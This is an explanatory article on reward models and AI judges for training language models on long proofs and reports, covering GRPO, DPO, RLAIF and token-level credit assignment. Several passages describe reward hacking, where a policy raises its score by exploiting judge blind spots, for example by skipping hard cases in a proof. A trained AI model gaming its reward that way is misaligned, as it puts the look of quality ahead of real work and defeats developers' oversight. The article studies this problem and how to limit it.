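# Reward models and AI feedback for training language models on long-form reasoning

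## What a learned reward is and why long answers are hard to judge

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rating its actions with a number, called the reward, and making highly rated actions more likely. A large language model trained this way, which researchers call the policy, writes an answer to a prompt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters based on the answer's reward. For an arithmetic question, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the answer with the known result. No such program exists for a mathematical proof in ordinary prose, a research report or a long explanation of a medical condition, so developers use a second model, called the judge or reward model, to assess the answer. Its assessment is a learned reward because it comes from a trained network rather than a fixed rule.

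Suppose the prompt asks for a proof that an equation has no whole-number solutions apart from the obvious ones. The policy writes a two-page proof. Near the bottom of the first page, the proof divides both sides by *x* − *y*, which is valid only if *x* and *y* differ, but never shows that they do. Every later line follows correctly from the one before it. The judge has to give the whole proof a single score.

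The reward is usually one number for the whole text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts this with the classical case of a thermostat, which switches a heater, measures the change in room temperature and then acts again. In the standard setup, a language model gets one prompt, writes one complete answer and receives one reward. If the answer contains a faulty division surrounded by sound algebra, both get the same credit or blame. Training repeats this cycle over many prompts, and methods such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) score several answers to the same prompt and reinforce the better ones. Many recipes also subtract a penalty as the policy drifts from its starting point, usually measured by the KL divergence, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

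### From preferences to a score

The classic way to build a judge begins with comparisons, since people tend to find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to give either one a mark. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

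$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the judge gives a complete proof 2.0 and the proof with the unjustified division 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the judge predicts that 82% of comparisons will favor the complete proof. Training adjusts the judge to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log σ(*r*<sub>chosen</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub>) over all pairs. If the annotator chose the complete proof, the loss for this pair is 0.20. If the annotator missed the unjustified division and chose the flawed proof, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes the two scores in the wrong direction, about four and a half times as hard.

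The usual choice is a scalar reward model, a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Its scores have no fixed zero. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 predict the same preference as 2.0 and 0.5. A high score therefore means that an answer is better than the alternatives, not that it is correct. A model trained only on pairs of flawed proofs can rank them perfectly without its scores showing how good a proof must be to be acceptable.

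Another textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), lists the assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only score differences matter, and the pairs are independent, with no annotator effects. These assumptions often fail in practice. For example, readers might prefer proof A to B because it is clearer, B to C because it is more complete, and C to A because it is shorter. No three scores can match all of these preferences, so the judge's scores will contradict at least one of them.

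### From human labels to AI feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make the comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made RLHF the standard recipe for chat assistants. The team collected human rankings of model outputs, trained a reward model on them and then trained the policy against that reward model. Evaluators preferred the outputs of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. RLHF takes a lot of human labor, typically tens of thousands of labels.

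Later that year, researchers at Anthropic replaced part of that labor with a model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used about ten plain-language principles in two stages. In the first, a helpful model answered prompts designed to elicit harmful text, then repeatedly criticized and rewrote its answer, each time under a randomly drawn principle. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the final versions. In the second stage, this model produced two answers to each prompt, and a language model chose the better one according to a principle. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices, called AI feedback, for harmlessness and on human labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant to earlier ones trained on human harmlessness labels.

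*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, tested what happens when AI labels replace human ones and everything else stays the same. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A large model labeled pairs of answers. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two results, because the order alone can sway the choice. They then trained one policy on the AI labels and one on human labels, and asked people to compare both with a baseline that had no reinforcement learning. On summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the AI-feedback policy to the baseline 71% of the time and the human-feedback policy 73% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. On harmlessness, 88% of the AI-feedback policy's answers were harmless, compared with 76% of the human-feedback policy's.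 The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

They also tried a direct variant without the separate reward model, which learns from answers the policy wrote early on and becomes outdated as the policy changes. In this variant, an off-the-shelf language model rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. In 74% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's. Most of the judges in current work on long answers derive from this method.

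All of this concerned short texts, which a human can compare in about a minute, so it gives little reason to think that an AI label on a two-page proof is as good as an expert's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes RLAIF as replacing a human's probability of preferring one answer with an AI's, so the outcome depends on how closely the two probabilities match and which way the AI's is biased. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. Noise partly cancels over many comparisons, but bias pushes every update in the same direction.

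### Rewards that a program can check

A verifiable reward does not need a learned judge. Lambert gives the example of asking for the sum of the primes below 20. A few lines of code extract the final number from the answer and assign a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the check can be a set of tests that the submitted code must pass. A proof-checking program can also verify each inference in a proof written in a formal language, but most mathematical writing is not in that form.

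The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 largely this way. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team used rule-based rewards for accuracy and format, and avoided neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large-scale training.

That term depends on a distinction between two measures of the same answer. The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes. It stands in for the quality that developers want, which they can only estimate. They do this with a gold evaluator, a stronger check that measures the policy's answers but isn't used to reward them. The gold evaluator can be an answer key, a panel of experts, or a more capable judge, though none of these is infallible. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises through the judge's errors while true quality stalls or falls. If the judge overlooks unjustified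 divisions and favors tidy answers, the policy gets a higher reward for dropping awkward cases than for working through them. This differs from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward may get an equally high proxy reward on prompts it has never seen, without giving better answers.

### Why long answers strain a judge

One weak paragraph slightly lowers the quality of a long essay, but one wrong step can make a proof worthless. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) states that a single wrong assertion can leave the rest of an argument locally valid but globally unsound, with no visible sign of the error. A reader who samples any ten lines of the two-page proof will probably find all ten correct.

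A judge that rarely errs on individual steps can also reject many correct long proofs. If it wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, independently each time, it will reject about a third of flawless forty-step proofs, since 0.99 to the fortieth power is 0.67. A more lenient judge would reject fewer correct proofs but miss more gaps.

Polished writing makes errors in long answers even harder to catch. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that flawed proofs with a rigorous-looking structure can deceive judges that assess the whole text at once, especially judges with little knowledge of the field. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5, a leading model at the time but since overtaken, assessed 48 machine-written proofs of two hard problems from the USA Mathematical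 Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven. Its static accuracy, meaning its agreement with the correct labels on a fixed set of answers, was therefore 41 out of 48, or about 85%. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepted, was about 15%. If these judgments had been used as rewards in training, every rewarded proof would have been wrong. Taking a majority vote over five judgments did not help, and neither did giving GPT-5 a correct solution to compare against.

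Often there is no correct solution to supply, as when someone asks for a new result or a survey of unsettled evidence. Even when there is one, a valid proof may take an entirely different route. Checking only the conclusion isn't enough, because a right conclusion can rest on bad reasoning. The equation in the example may in fact have no further solutions, even though the proof fails to show it. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) measured how common this is by having people examine the proofs behind correct final answers. Three models had similar final-answer accuracy, but for one of them, OpenAI's o3, only 59.5% of the correct answers came with a correct proof. A reward based only on the final answer would have scored the correct and flawed proofs the same.

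So somebody has to read the argument, and reading it properly can take as long as writing it. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of model-written solutions to competition problems, people spent more than 500 hours labeling every step as correct or not. The set contains 200 proofs, according to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), so each proof took at least two and a half hours on average. A training run can need judgments on many thousands of answers. A specialized step-checking model that had scored 78.3 on an older, easier benchmark scored 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*, so an automatic checker that does well on easier material won't necessarily do well on harder material.

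The problem persists with more capable models. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a question about elliptic curves that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve independent rounds of checks by frontier models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing papers, then found one that affected three places and suggested repairs. The twelve clean reports were weaker evidence than they seemed, presumably because the checkers tended to miss the same errors.

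Correctness is also only part of what makes a long answer good. A medical explanation should be accurate, complete, clear and suitably cautious, and a judge must weigh these qualities against each other. One approach is to give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the prompt. An answer can be strong on one quality and weak on another. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) gives models Elo ratings for the quality of their proofs beyond correctness. When the comparison included every solution with the right final answer, and not only the properly justified ones, Gemini 3 Flash's rating rose, and the solutions that raised it most were apparently those that reached the answer without justifying it. This is plausible, since the proof in the running example is shorter and cleaner because it leaves out the case where *x* equals *y*.

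Length itself makes answers harder to judge, at least for some judges. *LongRM* (2025) tested how well reward models chose the better of two responses as the context grew. Below 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), most did well, and one scored close to 100% on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all of them scored below 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Those models are now more than a year old, but *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that reward models still lagged significantly on long-form text. Their results varied with the position of the error and the length of the answer.

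### An early attempt: summarizing books in pieces

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) ran into the length problem when they set out to train a model to summarize whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They calculated that having a person read the book for each judgment would cost over fifty times as much as their alternative. The model, a version of GPT-3, couldn't process a whole novel at once either, because it could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time and the books averaged more than 100,000 words.

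They therefore cut each book into sections. The model summarized every section, then summarized the summaries in groups, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. People compared pairs of summaries at individual steps, judging them against only the text the model had received at that step, so nobody had to read the whole book. A reward model learned from their choices, and reinforcement learning trained a single policy for all levels of summary.

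For the final test, the researchers paid people to read 40 popular books from 2020. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, a score that human summaries also sometimes received, but on average the model remained well below the human writers. Mistakes low in the tree accumulated, so summaries of whole books scored worse than any of the individual steps. The context limit no longer applies, but proof verifiers that check one step at a time still rely on the idea of judging a long text in small pieces.

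Judges that see only part of a long answer can miss context they need. Wu and colleagues illustrated this problem with a model that summarized a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks the heroine for her hand. The chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Similarly, a judge that sees a line dividing by *x* − *y*, but not the page that introduces *x* and *y*, lacks the context to tell whether the two can be equal.

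## How scores become training updates

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, the usual algorithm for turning a judge's scores into policy updates. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward at each point in an answer, and uses the prediction as a baseline. Accurate predictions for every token are hard to learn because the judge usually scores only the finished text. GRPO drops the second network and uses the average score of several answers to the same prompt as its baseline.

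### One GRPO step

The policy writes a group of *G* answers to one prompt, and the judge scores each of them. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation, which gives each answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four proofs about the equation in the running example score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean is 0.5 and the population standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are about −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. The update makes the tokens of the fourth proof more likely and those of the other three less likely. If the fourth proof is the tidy one with the unjustified division, the policy learns to write more proofs like it. The advantage also depends on the other scores in the group. A score of 0.4 gives an advantage of −0.33 here, but it would give 1.73 if the other three proofs each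 scored 0.1.

Next comes the clipped update. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio ρ between its probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. It then maximizes the average over all tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With ε at 0.2, if a token starts at a probability of 0.10, the objective stops rewarding increases above 0.12 in a good answer and decreases below 0.08 in a bad one. Clipping limits how far one batch of scores can move the policy, but it matters only if the algorithm makes several updates on the same batch. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 answers per question and made one update per batch, so its ratios were all 1 and clipping had no effect. Its 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

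### Equal and nearly equal scores

If all four proofs get the same score, every deviation from the mean is zero and the group gives the policy no training signal, whether the proofs are all excellent or all worthless. This happens often with pass-or-fail rewards. If the policy solves a problem with probability *p*, then 16 answers all pass or all fail with probability *p*<sup>16</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>16</sup>, which is 44% for a problem it solves 95% of the time. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues at the Indian company Gnani.AI discarded such groups and sampled new ones (*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, 2026).

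Nearly equal scores cause more trouble, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies the differences between them. Scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 give the last answer an advantage of 1.73, slightly more than the proof that won by 0.6 in the earlier example. Yet a difference of 0.01 may be just noise in the judge's scoring. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that for one prompt from a training run, repeated scores for the same answer varied about as much as scores for different answers. They argue that the problem worsens as the policy improves, because its answers become more alike and so do their scores. In a later experimental run, the Gnani.AI team never divided by less than 0.05. In the formula above, that floor would cut the advantage of the 0.81 answer from 1.73 to 0.15.

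### The KL penalty

In GRPO, the penalty for drift is β times the KL divergence between the policy and a frozen reference, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence at each token from the policy's probability *p* and the reference's probability *q*:

$$\frac{q}{p} - \log\frac{q}{p} - 1$$

The estimate is zero when the two probabilities agree and positive otherwise. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the estimate is 0.19, and with the paper's β of 0.04 the penalty is about 0.008. The penalty slows all drift, so it applies when a policy learns to handle the case where *x* equals *y*, just as it would if the policy learned to hide that case.

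A penalty for moving away from a reference model is the most common guard against reward hacking, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), but a different regularizer did better in that paper's experiments. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found similar hacking at every penalty weight from 0 to 0.1 when the judge wrote no reasoning. A strong penalty can become larger than the reward late in training, so some teams periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. Others omit the penalty, as Gnani.AI did for its released model.

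### Rewards from comparisons

One way around bunched scores is to have the judge compare answers with each other. An answer's reward is then its win rate, the share of the other answers in its group that it beats:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,]$$

If the judge ranks four proofs consistently and without ties, their win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, however close they are in quality, so every group produces a full-sized update. But even if all four proofs are equally bad, one still wins and gets an advantage of 1.34. If the judge picked that winner more or less at random, the policy trains on noise.

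Comparing every answer with every other answer takes many judge calls. A group of *N* answers makes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so 16 answers make 120 pairs, which require 240 calls if the judge compares each pair in both orders. With 128 prompts per step, one update would take 30,720 calls, compared with 2,048 for scoring each answer once.

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the number of comparisons. *ArenaRL* first compares each answer with a reference answer, which the policy generates by always choosing the most probable token. The results seed a knockout tournament, and the number of comparisons grows linearly with group size. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) splits the group into random pairs, has the judge compare each pair in both orders, and drops pairs with conflicting verdicts. A group of 16 answers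 then needs only 16 judge calls, but each answer is compared with only one other.

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these choices by training a 7-billion-parameter policy to write research reports from web searches. The policy wrote eight answers per prompt, and a 72-billion-parameter judge evaluated them using rubrics. The table gives judge calls per prompt, training time, and the score on a benchmark of research reports after one pass through the data.

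| Reward | Judge calls | Hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores (average of five methods) | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 |
| One knockout tournament | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 |

The number of calls does not reliably predict training time. One tournament needs fewer calls than separate scoring but took five times as long, presumably because each round has to wait for the last and each call covers two long reports. The same 72-billion-parameter model served as judge in training and as grader on the benchmark, so the quality scores are not an independent measure. Each figure also comes from a single run, and the drop from three tournaments to four suggests that results vary a good deal between runs. After a second pass through the data,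 the best separate-scoring method reached 50.7 and the all-pairs method 50.6, while the best tournament setting reached 55.1.

### A ring of sixteen comparisons

The Gnani.AI team used a still simpler layout in an unreleased research branch. It arranged the 16 answers to a prompt in a ring and had the judge compare each answer with its neighbors, which took 16 calls instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each answer appeared once in the first position and once in the second, so a preference for either position canceled out. The judge, a 26-billion-parameter model that writes out its verdict, was not allowed to declare ties. The reward also included terms for staying in the right script, avoiding repetition and controlling the length of the reasoning.

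Raj and colleagues compared the trained policy with the checkpoint it started from. The policy gained 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, 8.8 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, 5.8 on graduate-level science questions and 2.7 on mathematics. Most of these benchmarks are graded by answer keys and tests, so the gains can't come only from matching the judge's preferences. Some of the improvement may come from format, because the trained policy left fewer answers empty or unfinished. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the ring, since the whole recipe changed at once.

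Other abilities got worse. On tasks that require copying a short span from a passage, the policy lost 24 to 38 points of F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. It found the right span about as often as before but now put it in a sentence, which typically added 9 to 17 tokens. In translation, it often copied the Indian-language source text, and when the target was English, the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%. The team later recovered 81% of the losses by training the policy to match the earlier checkpoint's token probabilities.

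Length was a separate problem. The judge never saw the policy's hidden reasoning, so its verdicts placed no limit on how long that reasoning became. The team tried three controls:

- A bonus for the shortest reasoning in the group drove the average length from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score went on improving.
- A target with penalties on both sides shortened the reasoning by 60% and cost more than 25 points on AIME, a mathematics competition.
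- A penalty only above a generous budget kept the judge's score up without pulling the policy toward a particular length, and the team adopted it.

The team also tried mixing in verifiable rewards, sending 70% of prompts to the judge and 30% to programs that checked answers. Between 35% and 49% of the program-checked groups were all correct or all wrong, so the algorithm discarded them. Every group from the judge was kept, because a forced ranking always produces some difference in scores. The actual mixture was therefore about 80% judged and 20% program-checked, and each step took 2.27 times as long because the policy had to keep generating replacement groups. The team stopped the run after thirty steps.

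### Learning from the best and worst answers

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips advantages and trains directly on pairs. Each pair has a chosen answer *y*<sub>c</sub> and a rejected answer *y*<sub>r</sub>, and the loss compares the policy π with a reference model π<sub>ref</sub>:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

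This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a different score. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. Before training, the policy and the reference agree, so both scores are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.31 once the policy makes the chosen answer *e*<sup>5</sup> (about 148) times more likely than the reference does and the rejected answer 148 times less likely. Over an answer of several hundred tokens, this is only a small change per token.

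DPO began as an offline method, with all pairs collected before training. In online DPO, the current policy writes a group of answers, the judge scores them, and the best and worst become the next pair. In the four-proof example, these are the proofs that scored 1.0 and 0.2. The update doesn't use the two proofs that scored 0.4 or the size of the gap between the best and worst scores.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For open-ended requests, a scalar reward model scored the answers used in training, and GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with a baseline's. The win rate was 27.3% before training, 53.2% after offline DPO, 83.1% after online DPO and 75.2% after GRPO. Semi-online DPO, which refreshed the model that writes the answers only once every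 ten updates, reached 81.6%. On a second benchmark, graded by GPT-4o, GRPO scored higher than online DPO, 54.3 to 50.4, so neither of the two is clearly better.

Training on fresh answers made a larger difference than the choice of loss. The gap between offline and online training was smaller in mathematics, where the researchers checked final answers against a key, but fresh answers still helped. Accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline DPO and to between 57.2% and 58.9% with the online and semi-online methods. Pairs collected in advance contain an earlier policy's mistakes, which may differ from the current policy's.

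### One model that writes and judges

The model being trained can also be the judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written instruction examples and 1,630 examples of grading. For each new prompt, the model then wrote four answers and graded each one three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a DPO pair. Training on nearly 4,000 such pairs produced the next model, which wrote and graded its own answers for another round of training.

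With GPT-4 as the judge, the three successive models' answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9%, 15.4% and 20.4% of the time. The models' grades also came to agree more closely with human rankings. The models did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and the researchers concluded that the loop mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. That is a serious limitation for proofs, where the judge has to recognize errors that the writer missed.

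A self-judging loop can also amplify its own errors. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often an 8-billion-parameter model agreed with GPT-5 when judging its own answers, then flipped some of the model's verdicts to lower that agreement. The task was to answer questions safely. At the original 84.8% agreement, answer quality, as judged by GPT-5, rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds. At 72.1% agreement, quality fell by 13.3 points, and at 17.0% it fell to 11.6%.

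The team then repeated the corrupted runs with a frozen judge. After the same first update, quality at 72.1% agreement fell another 12.8 points when the judge changed along with the policy, but only 0.1 points when the judge stayed fixed. So most of the damage came from the feedback loop, in which training on bad verdicts made the next verdicts worse. Self-play can also inflate scores without deliberate corruption. The exact threshold will differ elsewhere, as it did between the study's two model sizes.

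### Which passage earned the score

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so an unjustified division that takes up 15 of the fourth proof's 2,000 tokens gets an advantage of 1.67. Over many groups, some of these errors cancel, because training raises the probability of phrases that are equally common in good and bad proofs about as often as it lowers it. But it can take a great many answers to learn which rare step affected the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this credit assignment problem as an open area of research for language models.

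A direct approach is to estimate the value of each point in the answer. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes VinePPO, which stops partway through an answer, samples several continuations and averages their rewards. Subtracting this average from the final reward gives an advantage for that point. For one proof, sampling nine continuations at each of forty steps would give the judge 360 extra texts to read. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) instead trains a separate model to find the tokens relevant to each criterion in a rubric.

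Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, extract this information from the judge itself. The judge reads the answer and one criterion, then outputs a verdict *z*, either True or False. Inside the judge, each token *t* of the answer has an embedding **e**<sub>t</sub>, the list of numbers that represents it. A single backward pass gives the gradient of the verdict's log-probability with respect to every embedding, and multiplying gradient and embedding gives an attribution score:

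$$b_t = \mathbf{e}_t^{\top}\,\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_t}\log p_{\text{judge}}(z \mid x, y, c)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and *c* the criterion. The score estimates how much the token contributed to the verdict, compared with an all-zero embedding. A softmax converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and each token gets its share of the answer's reward.

Suppose an answer with a reward of 0.5 consists of four passages with shares of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying the reward by each share gives passage rewards of 0.05, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. Each passage's return is its own reward plus the rewards of all later passages, so the returns are 0.50, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.05. The algorithm then standardizes these returns across all tokens in the group. When the rewards are positive, the returns can only fall through the answer, so the formula tends to favor early passages whatever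 their merit. A criterion the answer fails adds no token rewards, so the method can show which passage satisfied a requirement but not where a missing step should have been.

Grad2Reward's judge was a frozen copy of the untrained policy, which avoids the feedback loop that Zhu and colleagues found. A larger independent grader scored the policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 32.2 before training, 39.5 after ordinary GRPO and 44.5 after Grad2Reward. The corresponding scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy were 45.5, 47.8 and 51.1. Across two medical datasets, ordinary GRPO took 1.7 to 1.9 times as many steps as Grad2Reward to reach the same results. Replacing the small policy's self-judge with a 30-billion-parameter model raised its HealthBench score only from 44.5 to 45.9.

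Spreading the reward over tokens isn't enough by itself. When the researchers used the size of each gradient but ignored its direction, the small policy scored 38.7 or 38.0 on HealthBench, depending on how they measured size. Both scores are slightly below ordinary GRPO's.

A later paper, *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), also relies on direction. Its method keeps GRPO's advantage for the whole answer but redistributes it among the tokens. A token gets more weight if, according to the reward model's gradient, GRPO's upcoming change to its probability would raise the reward. The method had higher average scores than GRPO in all four settings tested, with policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the tests used general instructions rather than long proofs.

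Both methods depend on what influenced the judge's score. If the judge failed to detect the unjustified division, its gradients don't reliably identify that line as a fault, and the line may even receive part of the reward.

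## Scalar and generative reward models

Every reward model reads the prompt and at least one answer. Developers can also give it a rubric, a reference solution or a second answer for comparison. A scalar reward model outputs only a number, while a generative reward model outputs text that sometimes includes reasoning and ends in a score or a preference.

### A number, a verdict or an argument

A scalar reward model starts as an ordinary language model, which computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token it reads. An added layer multiplies the last token's hidden state by learned weights and sums the results into one score. Developers can train this layer on pairs of answers, or as a classifier on answers labeled correct or incorrect. The classifier's output estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Either way, the model has to detect every error in a single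 pass over the text.

The simplest generative judge replaces the layer with a question. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, appended "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to each solution and trained a model to predict the right word. The score is the probability of "Yes". This judge did about as well as a scalar classifier or slightly better. Larger gains came from having the model write a step-by-step check *v* before the verdict:

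$$r(x,y) = p(\text{Yes}\mid x, y, v), \qquad v \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y)$$

In one of their examples, two streaming services cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off for buying both. The solution charged 8 dollars for the pair instead of 16. The scalar classifier scored it 0.999, while the reasoning judge recomputed the price and scored it 0.0015. Similarly, a reasoning judge reading the proof that divides by *x* − *y* can note that the step requires *x* ≠ *y*, then check whether the proof shows it.

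The advantage was smaller on average than in that example. Zhang and colleagues trained judges on grade-school problems and had them pick the best of 32 solutions to college-level problems. The scalar classifier's picks were correct 53.0% of the time and the reasoning judge's 56.1%. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports a wider gap. A reasoning judge averaged 89.4 on four benchmarks, while the strongest open scalar model averaged 84.3. That judge also received written principles, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

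### Reading a graded score

A judge that writes a whole number from 1 to 5 can give only five different rewards, so many answers tie. The probabilities it assigns to the possible scores are more informative. Suppose it assigns these probabilities to two proofs:

| | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof A | 20% | 50% | 30% | 4.1 |
| Proof B | 40% | 50% | 10% | 3.7 |

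The most likely score is 4 for both proofs, but their weighted averages differ. Lee and colleagues computed their direct AI-feedback reward as a weighted average of this kind. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) similarly turns a verifier's confidence into a reward.

A judge's token probabilities are probably less useful after it has written out its reasoning. Once it has written that a step is wrong, it will usually answer "No", so most of the uncertainty is in which reasoning it produces. Developers therefore sample several judgments and average them. Zhang and colleagues averaged the probability of "Yes" over 32 samples.

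In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much sampling several judgments improves accuracy. Their 27-billion-parameter judge, DeepSeek-GRM, writes its own evaluation principles, then a critique, then a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks was 67.9% with one judgment, 70.6% when the scores from eight were added together, and 71.0% with 32. Using a second model, trained to recognize correct judgments, to discard the less promising half of the 32 raised accuracy to 72.8%. A plain scalar model gains nothing from resampling because it returns the same number each time. A hybrid that wrote a critique before applying a scalar layer gained only 0.3 points from eight samples, since its score hardly changed when the critique did.

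Averaging still can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

### One answer at a time or two

A pairwise judge compares two answers directly, so it can detect that one proof handles the case *x* = *y* and the other skips it. However, its verdict may depend on which answer comes first. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang et al., 2025) measured this position bias on pairs of answers to problems with checkable solutions. Its 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge was right 59.2% of the time in one order and 58.4% in the other, but it was right in both orders on only 39.1% of pairs. Swapping the answers changed its verdict on 36.8% of pairs. Rewarding the judge during training only when it was right in both orders reduced that share to 28.7%.

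The bias can run in either direction. On JudgeBench, a harder set of pairs, an untrained Llama model was right 67.4% of the time in one order and 42.3% in the other. An earlier judge built on the same model scored 38.2% and 62.8% in the same two orders.

A pointwise judge scores each answer separately, so it has no position bias within a pair, but it can give both answers the same score. The 8-billion-parameter pointwise version of J1, trained on the same pairs, tied on 9.4% of the checkable pairs and scored the better answer higher on 53.8%. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that pointwise judges do better when a pairwise judge has to be right in both orders. But that standard favors pointwise judges, because a pairwise judge that guessed at random would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, while random pointwise scores would put the better answer first almost half the time. If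 a coin toss settled every tie and every pairwise verdict that changed with the order of the answers, the pointwise judge's accuracy would be about 58.5% and the pairwise judge's 57.5%. At 70 billion parameters, both would reach about 72%.

On these pairs, the choice of format matters less for accuracy than for compute, because pairwise judging can take many more calls in GRPO.

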